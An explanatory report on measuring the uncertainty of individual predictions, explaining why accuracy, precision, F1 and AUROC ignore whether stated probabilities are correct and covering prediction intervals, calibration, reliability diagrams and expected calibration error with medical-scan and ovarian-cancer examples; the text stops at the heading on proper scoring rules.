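# Measuring the uncertainty of individual predictions: why accuracy, precision and F1 are not enough, and what to use instead

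## What a prediction can say about its own uncertainty

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, or labels. A regression model predicts a number. Developers fit both kinds of model to past cases with known outcomes, then apply them to new cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Some of the new predictions will be wrong. The uncertainty of an individual prediction is the doubt that remains about that one case, and uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning devoted to measuring it.

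Evaluations often report how frequently a model's labels are right across a test set, a collection of cases with known outcomes that the developers kept out of training. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out that a patient wants to know how far to trust her own medical test result, not how reliable the test is on average.

### Forms of output

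Suppose a scan shows a mass that may be a benign tumour, a malignant tumour or an infection. A model can return its result in several forms, shown here with invented numbers.

| Form of output | Example |
|---|---|
| Point prediction | benign |
| Probability for each label | benign 70%, malignant 26%, infection 4% |
| Prediction set | {benign, malignant} |
| p-value for each label | benign 0.64, malignant 0.18, infection 0.02 |
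| Abstention | no label; the scan goes to a radiologist |
| Prediction interval, for a numerical outcome | diameter in six months: 14 to 22 mm |

A point prediction is a single label or number with no statement of uncertainty. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguish classical models, which output point predictions, from models with uncertainty, which output a distribution. For the scan, the distribution is a list of three probabilities that sum to 100%, because exactly one label is right. The probability of the chosen label, here 70%, is the model's confidence.

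A prediction set lists the labels that remain possible answers for a case. Each set is built to meet a target, such as that 95% of sets should contain the true label. Conformal prediction is a common way to build them. It uses labelled cases held out of training to choose the threshold for including a label.

Each p-value measures how well the scan fits one label. The 0.02 for infection means that only 2% of past cases fitted their own true labels at least as badly as this scan fits "infection". The p-values are not probabilities of the labels, so they need not sum to 1. The prediction set in the table contains every label with a p-value above 0.05.

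Researchers have studied abstention, also called a reject option, since at least 1970. For a numerical outcome, a model can output a mean and a standard deviation, from which an interval can be calculated. If the mean is 18 mm, the standard deviation is 2 mm and the distribution is normal (bell-shaped), the range from 14 to 22 mm holds about 95% of the probability.

### Counting right and wrong labels

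The usual measures of a classifier are calculated from a confusion matrix, a table that counts the cases for each combination of true and predicted label. Suppose the task is only to separate malignant masses from all others, and the test set has 1,000 scans.

| | Predicted malignant | Predicted not malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Truly malignant | 90 true positives (TP) | 30 false negatives (FN) |
| Truly not malignant | 70 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

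Four measures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 900 / 1,000 = 90%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 160 = 56%
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 120 = 75%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 180 / 280 = 64%

Low recall means that the model misses many malignant tumours. Low precision means that many of its "malignant" labels are wrong. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that lies closer to the smaller value and falls to zero if either one is zero (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020, *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*).

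Precision, recall and F1 depend on which label the evaluator treats as positive. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing mathematics written in the proof-checking language Lean, treats faulty items as positive, as the example above treats malignant tumours. If "not malignant" were the positive label in that example, the same 1,000 predictions would have a precision of 96% and a recall of 92%. With three or more labels, the evaluator can compute precision and recall for each label, as *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) describes.

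### Three kinds of interval

Researchers use the word "interval" for ranges that answer quite different questions. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the mean diameter of all benign tumours of some type. If N measurements have the average m and their standard deviation σ is known, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the standard formula for normally distributed data, which at the 95% level is

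m ± 1.96 × σ / √N.

With 400 tumours, an average of 18 mm and σ = 4 mm, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 17.6 to 18.4 mm. The 95% means that if researchers drew many samples of 400 and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

A prediction interval is a range for the outcome of one new case. For the next tumour from the same population it is

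m ± 1.96 × σ × √(1 + 1/N),

or about 10 to 26 mm. The extra 1 under the root stands for the variation between individual tumours, and no amount of data removes it. With 1,600 tumours instead of 400, the confidence interval shrinks by half, to 17.8–18.2 mm, while the prediction interval stays at about 10 to 26 mm. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) makes the same point about forecasts of reoffending, where the width of such intervals was a matter of dispute.

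The error bar on a model's measured accuracy is a confidence interval too, but the unknown quantity is the accuracy the model would have over the whole population of cases. For an accuracy p measured on n independent cases, the approximate 95% error bar is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 cases, this is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.019, or about 2 percentage points either way. The margin is much wider for small test sets. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a paper on classifying autism, uses Wilson's formula, a refinement that is more reliable for small samples and for accuracies near 100%. It finds that 57 right answers out of 60 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 86.3% to 98.3%. One more error would have lowered the measured accuracy from 95.0% to 93.3%.

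Such error bars matter for judging a model as a whole, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires them from companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices, but they do not show which predictions are doubtful. One model might make all of its 100 errors on blurred scans, while another spreads 100 errors evenly over the test set. Both have an accuracy of 90% plus or minus 2 points, yet the first model's prediction on a clear scan deserves far more trust than the second's. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied such error bars across 24 medical imaging tasks, and they describe the uncertainty of individual predictions as fundamentally different from the uncertainty they measured.

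An average effect can differ greatly from the effect on one person. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) simulates a trial with 50,000 participants in which a treatment cures 3% of people, harms 1% and does nothing for the other 96%. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from 0.0174 to 0.0223, so the treatment clearly has a small benefit on average. The 95% prediction interval for the effect on one person contains only zero. Both results are correct, but the trial cannot identify the people who benefit.

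Experts also confuse the precision of an estimated average with the spread of individual outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the precision of the average could greatly overestimate the effect of a treatment, whereas those who also saw the spread judged it more accurately. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Valdenegro-Toro uses "confidence interval" for a range meant to contain the outcome of a single case, which this report calls a prediction interval.

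### Why one outcome cannot test a probability

Suppose a model gives a tumour an 80% probability of being benign, and the tumour turns out to be malignant. The 80% may still have been correct, since one in five such tumours should be malignant. A benign result would also be only weak evidence that the 80% was correct. Its probability is 0.8 if the 80% is correct and 0.6 if the correct figure is 60%, so it favours 80% over 60% by a ratio of only 4 to 3.

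The same caution applies to striking errors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate overconfidence with two images that EfficientNet, an image classifier, mislabelled as a typewriter keyboard and a stone wall, with probabilities of 83% and 88%. Even a classifier with sound probabilities would get about one in six of its 83% predictions wrong, and about one in eight of its 88% predictions. The two images are examples of confident errors, but showing that such errors are too frequent requires a count over many images.

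Probabilities can be tested over many predictions. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the difference between predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 by the number of events one expects to occur out of 100, roughly 60 and roughly 90 respectively. If 100 independent scans each receive an 80% probability of being benign, the expected count is 80, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. A count of 60 would be five standard deviations too low and would discredit the probabilities. A count of exactly 80 would be more than 9,000 times as likely if the probability for each scan were 80% as it would be if the probability were 60%. Evaluators therefore either group cases with similar stated probabilities and count outcomes, or score each prediction against its outcome and average the scores. Prediction sets also have to be evaluated over many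 cases, because a single set either contains the true label or misses it.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) shows why it is hard for an evaluator to find the true probability for one patient and compare it with the model's. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. That figure presumably comes from women with the same gene mutation. Grouping her by age or family history as well would give another figure, and each added trait shrinks the group until she is its only member and no frequency can be calculated. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Dawid avoids it by comparing forecasts with outcomes over many cases, which doesn't require believing in a "true" individual probability.

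*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that when no two cases share exactly the same features, no procedure can verify from finite data that a forecaster without built-in randomness is right about every individual case. Disagreements between models are easier to settle. If one model gives a series of scans an 80% probability of being benign and another gives the same scans 50%, enough outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) observes. The patient's question about her own case can therefore be answered only indirectly, by looking at how similar predictions turned out in similar cases.

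### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty about a case can come from noise or ignorance. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is variation in the outcome that even the best possible model can't predict from the available information. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little data or an unsuitable model, and more knowledge can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases, but can look up only the word's meaning in a dictionary.

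A single probability hides the difference. Suppose two equally plausible models both give a tumour a 50% chance of being malignant. The doubt is then all noise, as far as the models can show. If one model gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is again 50%, but most of the doubt now comes from the disagreement. Haußmann and colleagues set out the general rule, which for a yes-or-no outcome reads

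total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between models.

In the first case this is 0.25 + 0 and in the second 0.0475 + 0.2025, so the total is 0.25 both times.

The boundary between noise and what a model can learn depends on the available information and the model. Two types of tumour that look identical on one scan may separate clearly on a second scan with a contrast agent, so a model that uses both scans can learn a difference that the first model could not. The source of the doubt matters when a doctor can order another test, collect more examples or wait, but it may not matter if she must decide at once.

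### Reliable and informative

Every form of output can be judged on whether it is reliable and whether it is informative. It is reliable if outcomes agree with the stated uncertainty over many cases, and informative if it narrows down what will happen in the particular case.

Dawid shows the difference between the two with a pair of weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always announces a 50% chance of rain. The other announces either 0% or 100% and is always correct. Both are reliable because rain falls as often as each of them states, but only the second helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. For the scan, a set with all three labels always contains the correct one but is no help. A set with one label is as specific as possible but may be wrong far too often.

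André and colleagues require their error bars to be reliable first and precise second. The same order suits individual predictions, because a narrow range that misses too often misleads its user, while an overly wide one at least shows that the prediction is uncertain. Models that abstain need both checks too. A model that passes 95 of every 100 scans to the radiologist can be right about the other five and still save almost no work.

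## What accuracy, precision and F1 leave out

Most classifiers give each case a probability, then use a rule to turn that probability into a label. With two classes, the rule is usually to give the positive label to cases whose probability of being positive is at or above a decision threshold, and the negative label to the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, a scan with a 51% probability of being malignant and a scan with a 99% probability both get the label "malignant".

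Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are calculated from the four counts in the confusion matrix, which depend only on the predicted labels and the true classes. If the model's probabilities change but every case stays on the same side of the threshold, the labels stay the same, and so does every measure calculated from the counts. With three or more labels, the model usually picks the most probable one, so the measures stay the same as long as each case's most probable label does.

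Accuracy can stay the same even when predicted probabilities change greatly. At a threshold of 0.5, a developer could replace every probability above 0.5 with 0.51, or with 1, without affecting accuracy. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) states formally that a score cannot distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of a threshold if it depends only on which side they fall.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use 5,000 simulated cases to show that wrong probabilities can have the same accuracy as correct ones. Each case has a number z, and its true probability of being positive is 1/(1 + e^−z). They calculated one set of probabilities from z, another from half of z and a third from twice z, so only the first set is correct. For a case with z = 2, the three probabilities are 88%, 73% and 98%. Halving or doubling z never changes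 its sign, so no probability crosses 0.5, and all three sets have an accuracy of 0.769.

*Pandora's Regret* (2026) points out that researchers still routinely use accuracy to rank models that output probabilities. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences outside healthcare, where more than half of the papers used it. Fewer than 15% used a measure that scores the probabilities themselves.

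### Three models with the same labels

Suppose three models, A, B and C, classify a test set of 100 scans, 50 malignant and 50 benign. They agree on every label, are right about 45 scans in each class, and differ only in their confidence. Each model therefore has 45 true positives, 45 true negatives, 5 false positives and 5 false negatives, so its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all equal 0.90.

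| Model | Confidence | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| C, clear scans | 0.975 | 80 | 78 | 0.975 |
| C, doubtful scans | 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |

Model A's confidence matches its results, but model B's is too high. At a confidence of 0.99 on each of 100 cases, model B should have made about one error, and it made ten. If each prediction really had a 0.99 probability of being correct and the cases were independent, ten or more errors would occur in fewer than one in ten million such test sets. A doctor who relied on model B's confidence would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of ten.

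Model C's confidence also agrees with its results and is more informative than model A's. Eight of the ten errors are among the 20 scans with a confidence of 0.60, so a radiologist with time to recheck 20 scans could choose those. Model A gives no reason to recheck one scan before another, and 20 scans picked at random would contain two errors on average.

Accuracy is an average over all of a model's predictions, and the chance of being right can differ from one prediction to another. If a model is right 90% of the time, a scan picked at random has a 90% chance of a correct label when nothing else is known about it. Model A assigns that average to every case. But the same labels can include a group that is right 97.5% of the time and a group that is right 60% of the time, as in model C. A patient whose scan is in the second group has a 40% chance of a wrong label, four times what the accuracy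 suggests.

### When the probabilities improve and the scores fall

In the example above, the measures stay the same while the probabilities differ. The measures can also get worse when the probabilities improve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers fitted it to data from 5,909 patients. The test data came from 894 women who joined a later study between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour.

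Doctors can use the estimate to choose between advanced surgery, which suits a malignant tumour, and conservative surgery. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is at least 10%. At exactly 10%, nine women have a benign tumour for every one with a malignant tumour. The threshold therefore implies that the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman with a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of unnecessary advanced surgery to a woman with a benign one.

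ADNEX's estimates were too low for the women in the test data. The probabilities added up to about 353 expected malignant tumours, and there were 434. Van Calster and colleagues corrected this by recalibration, an adjustment that brings stated probabilities into line with observed frequencies. They converted each probability p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and chose the numbers a and b in

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

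to fit the women's actual outcomes as well as possible. They then applied the 10% threshold to the original and the new probabilities.

| | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Precision | 0.716 | 0.614 |
| Recall | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Women at or above the threshold | 578 | 696 |
| of these, malignant | 414 | 427 |
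| of these, benign | 164 | 269 |

The recalibrated counts follow from the published rates. Recalibration improved the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, but lowered accuracy, precision and F1. An evaluator who looked only at those three metrics would have rejected the recalibration.

Recalibration raised the low estimates, for example from 6% to about 15%, and moved 118 more women above the 10% threshold. Of these, 13 had malignant tumours and 105 had benign ones. Accuracy gives every label the same weight, so it fell by (105 − 13)/894, or about 0.10. The 10% threshold gives each malignant tumour nine times the weight of an unnecessary operation, so the 13 additional malignant tumours count as 117 and slightly outweigh the 105 additional unnecessary operations. Net benefit, which uses this weighting, rose from 0.443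 to 0.444.

This conflict arises whenever the threshold is far from 50%. Among women with a 20% risk, four out of five on average don't have cancer. The 10% rule should still label them all "high risk", so most of those labels will be wrong. A model that understates their risk as 5% labels them all "low risk", which raises accuracy but misses the cancers. By the study's estimate of the overall shift, women given a 10% risk by the original ADNEX model had a real risk of roughly 20%. The 10% threshold therefore acted as a threshold of about 20%, which is closer to the 50% that maximises accuracy.

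Van Calster and colleagues tested the correction on the same 894 women they had fitted it to, which weakens the evidence that the probabilities improved. Fitting it this way necessarily makes the average recalibrated probability equal the share of malignant tumours in that group. Some of the gain in the Brier score would probably disappear with new patients, although a correction with only two fitted numbers has little room to overfit 894 women. Accuracy fell because raising low estimates moves women over a 10% threshold, and most women near that threshold have benign tumours.

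The same paper also contains a simulation that avoids this weakness, because the correct probabilities are known. It used 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, with an event that happened to about 30% of them, and compared the true probabilities with ten distorted versions, again at a threshold of 10%. Seven of the distorted versions had a higher average accuracy than the true probabilities and five had a higher F1, but none had a better Brier score. The true probabilities had an accuracy of 0.408. The most accurate version, at 0.737, divided every probability below 0.5 by ten and pushed every other probability close to 1. Its Brier score was 0.232, which is worse than the 0.177 for the true probabilities and worse than the score from giving everyone the same 30%.

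### How F1 failed both tests

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) uses two criteria to review 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. A measure should be proper, which means that incorrect probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. It should also have a clear focus, so that it either describes statistical performance alone or judges decisions and properly accounts for the consequences of each kind of error. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

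Accuracy and precision failed the test of properness, for the reason the ovarian cancer data illustrate, but passed the test of focus because they only describe how often labels are right. F1 failed the test of focus because it leaves out true negatives. Leaving them out amounts to a judgement about which results matter, but the formula doesn't tie that judgement to the consequences of a real decision.

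Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out the threshold that F1 favours. The formula for F1 can be rewritten as

F1 = 2TP / (predicted positives + actual positives).

Suppose an evaluator labels one more case positive, and the correct probability that it is positive is s. The numerator of F1 grows by 2s on average, and the denominator grows by 1. This raises F1 if 2s is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach.

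The threshold that maximises F1 depends on the quality of the model rather than the consequences of its errors. A strong model with a best F1 of 0.90 has a threshold of 0.45, and a weak model with a best F1 of 0.40 has a threshold of 0.20. If both models correctly give a patient a 30% probability of cancer, maximising F1 means labelling her positive with the weak model and negative with the strong one, even though the consequences of missing her cancer are the same in both cases.

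When labels are chosen to maximise F1, a patient's label can depend on the other patients in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% probability of being positive. It should get the positive label if it has the highest probability in its batch. It should get the negative label in a large batch where every other case has a probability of 50%, because the best F1 is then close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3.

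A high F1 may reflect a good model or only a common positive class. Suppose a model cannot tell the cases apart and gives each one the same probability, equal to the overall share b of positives. Its F1 is highest when every case is labelled positive. Recall is then 1, precision is b, and F1 is 2b/(1 + b), which is 0.18 if 10% of cases are positive, 0.67 if half are and 0.95 if 90% are.

Van Calster and colleagues make an exception for some measures at particular thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is proper in the weaker sense that other probabilities can match the true ones' score but not beat it. They say the same of F1 when the threshold equals the share of positives in the population. The result of Lipton and colleagues implies that this holds in general only when that share is half the best F1. In the simulation, the share was 0.30 and half the best F1 was about 0.28, which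 may be why no distorted version of the true probabilities scored higher than the true ones there.

### Rare classes

Class imbalance, a large difference in the number of cases per class, causes a separate problem. Accuracy is a weighted average of two rates:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity,

where π is the share of positive cases and specificity is the share of negative cases that get the negative label. If positives are rare, π is small and recall hardly affects the result.

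Baygin and colleagues construct a test set of 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. A rule that labels everyone healthy has an accuracy of 0.990. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 patients, but also flags 495 healthy people, has an accuracy of 0.949. The rule scores higher on accuracy even though it finds none of the patients.

The same example shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of confidence in a single label. The screening model classifies 94.9% of people correctly, but only 80 of the 575 people it flags have the disease, a precision of 0.139. Someone who is flagged therefore has about a one in seven chance of having the disease, but if she reads that the model is 95% accurate, she may conclude that she is almost certainly ill.

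Precision comes closer to what she wants to know, but it depends heavily on how common the disease is:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

Baygin and colleagues calculate that, with recall fixed at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, precision is 0.889 if half of the people have the disease and 0.008 if one in a thousand does. Precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore be very misleading in a population where the disease is rare. Precision is also an average over everyone with a positive label, so it does not distinguish a person with a stated risk of 51% from one with a stated risk of 99%.

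F1 avoids giving a high score to a rule that finds nobody, since F1 is zero when there are no true positives. But it does this by ignoring true negatives. With 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, F1 is 0.90 whether the test set has no true negatives, meaning the model mislabelled every negative case, or 10,000, meaning it mislabelled about one in a thousand of the negative cases.

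For problems with more than two classes, researchers often report macro F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Baygin and colleagues give an example with classes of 800, 150 and 50 cases, in which accuracy is 0.890 but macro F1 is 0.707 because F1 for the smallest class is 0.444. Macro F1 makes this weakness easier to see than accuracy does, but it still doesn't show whether the model gave its wrong predictions a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99.

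Other measures deal with imbalance better. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 0.500 for the rule that labels everyone healthy and 0.875 for the screening model. The Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between true and predicted labels, uses all four counts and does not change when the evaluator swaps the positive and negative classes. But both measures are calculated from the confusion matrix, so the threshold argument applies to them too. Models A, B and C all have a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.80.

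Van Calster and colleagues think that class imbalance has received too much attention. A disease's rarity does not determine how much harm a missed case does. A measure that gives more weight to the rare class may happen to suit a decision in which missed cases are very harmful, but the evaluator would do better to state directly how harmful each kind of error is.

### Why AUROC does not fill the gap

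Many evaluators avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the share of negative cases wrongly labelled positive, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as one half. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank positive cases above negative ones no better than chance, and 1 means every positive case scores higher than every negative case.

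AUROC uses more information than a set of labels. For models A, B and C there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one malignant and one benign scan. Model A gives a 0.90 probability of malignancy to 45 malignant and 5 benign scans, and 0.10 to the rest. This puts 2,025 pairs in the right order and leaves 450 tied, so the AUROC is (2,025 + 225)/2,500 = 0.90. If model C's doubtful scans and its errors are split evenly between the classes, its four probability levels (0.975, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.025) give an AUROC of 0.96, which is higher because model C orders the pairs better.

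But model B has the same AUROC as model A. It replaces 0.90 with 0.99 and 0.10 with 0.01, which keeps the scans in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so as long as the order is preserved, it stays the same however wrong the probabilities become. The three sets of probabilities that Baygin and colleagues built from z, half of z and twice z all have an AUROC of 0.825.

In a more drastic example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91. But no woman would have a stated risk above 1%, so the 10% rule would send even those with the most obvious cancers to conservative surgery. The AUROC also stayed the same when the researchers recalibrated the model, so it showed neither the original error nor the correction. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* finds that AUROC is the dominant measure for models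 of appendicitis in children, although AUROC does not show whether any predicted probability is correct.

Some researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for rare diseases because they think AUROC looks too favourable. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, making positives rarer left AUROC at 0.866 but reduced average precision, a common estimate of that area, from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower number reflects how many false alarms a user would face. But average precision also depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them by 100 would not change it either. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that AUROC is misleading when a disease is rare. They recommend it for measuring how well a model separates the classes, alongside a check of the probabilities themselves.

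AUROC also has a hidden assumption about how bad different errors are. Flores and colleagues build on a 2009 result by the statistician David Hand, which shows that when a model's probabilities are correct, its AUROC is equivalent to an average loss from errors over many thresholds. The model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. Comparing two models by AUROC, even on the same patients, may therefore mean using a different assumption for each about how bad it is to miss a cancer. This matters less if the user only needs a ranking. For example, a hospital that gives its available intensive-care beds to the patients at highest risk needs the right order but not the exact probabilities.

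### When accuracy is the right measure

Accuracy does answer the right question for some users. Let a false positive cost c and a false negative cost 1 − c. The average cost per case is then

R = (c × FP + (1 − c) × FN) / n,

where n is the number of cases. If both errors cost the same, c is ½ and R is half the share of wrong labels, so accuracy = 1 − 2R. As Flores and colleagues note, ranking models by accuracy is then the same as ranking them by cost. The ideal threshold in this situation is 0.5. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, moving the threshold to 0.5 was enough to stop any distorted version from beating the true probabilities on accuracy.

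Suppose a machine sorts a company's parcels into two bins, and redirecting a misplaced parcel costs one euro, whichever bin it was in. Nobody reads the machine's confidence or rechecks doubtful parcels. Models A, B and C are equally good for this company because they make the same mistakes, which cost the same to fix. The company would have no reason to test their probabilities unless it later decided to have staff inspect some of the parcels.

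Flores and colleagues argue that such conditions are rare in practice. In criminal sentencing, accuracy gives equal weight to a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release, which conflicts with most legal and ethical traditions. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may lead to death, and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these harms differently. If the costs of errors are unequal but known, an evaluator can still use labels alone by weighting each kind of error separately. If the costs vary from patient to patient, each patient needs a different threshold, and the predicted probabilities have to be right at all of those thresholds.

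Precision usefully describes a group of labels when it is reported with the matching figure for negative labels. For the recalibrated ADNEX model at the 10% threshold, 61% of the women above the threshold had a malignant tumour, as did 3.5% of those below it. A hospital can use these figures to plan its operating lists if its patients resemble the women in the study.

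## Testing stated probabilities: calibration and scoring rules

An evaluator can test a model's probabilities on an ordinary test set, using the stated probability and the outcome for each case. She can start with a reliability diagram, which shows where the probabilities are too high or too low. The expected calibration error summarizes that diagram in one number. A proper scoring rule reflects both calibration and how informative the probabilities are.

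### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. To draw one for a classifier's confidence:

1. Sort the cases into bins by confidence, for example 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on up to 1.
2. For each bin, calculate the average confidence and the share of correct labels.
3. Plot one point per bin, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct labels on the vertical axis.
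4. Draw the diagonal, where the two are equal, and give each point an error bar.

The model is overconfident in a bin if the point is below the diagonal, and underconfident if it is above. Model A from the previous section has one point, on the diagonal at 0.90. Model B's point is 0.09 below the diagonal, because its confidence is 0.99 and its share of correct labels is 0.90. Model C has two points, both on the diagonal.

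*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at the average confidence of its bin, not at the bin's midpoint. For model B, using the midpoint of the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would make the gap look like 0.05 when it is 0.09.

The error bars matter because bins often contain few cases. Model C gave a confidence of 0.60 to only 20 scans, so the 95% error bar on that point extends 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or 0.21, either way. The point is on the diagonal, but the true share of correct labels could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. According to Van Calster and colleagues, early guidance recommended at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin contains, and prints a histogram of the confidences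 above the diagram.

The horizontal axis can also show the probability of one particular outcome, such as a malignant tumour. A point above the diagonal then means the model underestimates the risk. If a model's probabilities are too extreme, its points lie above the diagonal on the left, where the probabilities are too low, and below it on the right, where they are too high.

Van Calster and colleagues drew this kind of diagram for ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, and almost the whole curve is above the diagonal. The main problem was that the predicted probabilities were too low overall, as the ratio of observed to expected malignant tumours was 1.23. The calibration slope, the number b in the recalibration formula of the previous section, was 0.93. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 1.05, so there was no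 clear sign of this.

Bins in these diagrams can group cases with quite different probabilities. Smoothing methods such as loess avoid this by estimating the observed frequency at each stated probability from nearby cases, giving the closest ones the most weight. The result is a continuous curve whose shape depends on how wide a neighbourhood the evaluator chooses. Van Calster and colleagues prefer smoothed plots with confidence intervals to any single-number summary, because a model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones, and a single number does not show the direction of the error. Significance tests of calibration do not show it either.

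### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the points of the diagram and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. ECE is 0 for model A, 0.09 for model B and 0 for model C. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics for classifiers and object detectors, many of which researchers devised because ECE has several faults.

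ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 scans a confidence of 0.81 and labels 49 of them correctly. It gives another 50 a confidence of 0.99 and labels 41 correctly. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.17, so ECE is 0.17. With five bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.8 to 1.0. The average confidence and the share of correct labels in that bin are both 0.90, so ECE is 0, because the underconfidence in one group cancels the overconfidence in the other. For the same reason, *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that a wildly wrong individual prediction may have little effect on ECE.

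Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but each bin contains fewer cases, so its gap is noisier. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations in either direction count as error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has ten equally large groups of cases, with confidences of 0.525, 0.575 and so on up to 0.975. Its ECE would average about 0.10 on 100 cases, which is worse than model B's 0.09, but about 0.01 on 10,000 cases. ECE values from test sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

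*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows in simulations that this bias is greater for better-calibrated models. For a badly overconfident model, random variation increases some measured gaps and decreases others, and the effects roughly balance, but when the true gap is zero, random variation can only increase the measured one. Comparing ECE before and after recalibration can therefore understate the improvement.

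The ADNEX results show this bias. After recalibration, ECE was 0.017, but its 95% confidence interval lay entirely above that estimate, from 0.019 to 0.050. Van Calster and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the same 894 women, and each resample adds noise, which pushes ECE up.

With three or more labels, the standard version of ECE uses only the probability of the most likely label and ignores how the model divides the rest, which matters if the second most likely diagnosis is the dangerous one. Even with two labels, errors for one can cancel errors for the other. Suppose a model labels 200 scans, each with a confidence of 0.80. It is correct for 70 of the 100 scans it labels benign and 90 of the 100 it labels malignant. Its overall accuracy is 160 out of 200, which matches its confidence, so ECE is 0. But 30% of the scans with a stated 20% risk of malignancy are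 malignant, as are 90% of those with a stated 80% risk, so the model understates the risk by 10 percentage points in both groups. Class-wise ECE, which tests the probability of each label separately and averages the results, is 0.10 here.

ECE can also look small when the probabilities are small. If a model gives everyone a 0.1% risk of a disease that 1% of them have, its probabilities are too low by a factor of ten, but ECE is only 0.009.

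### Proper scoring rules

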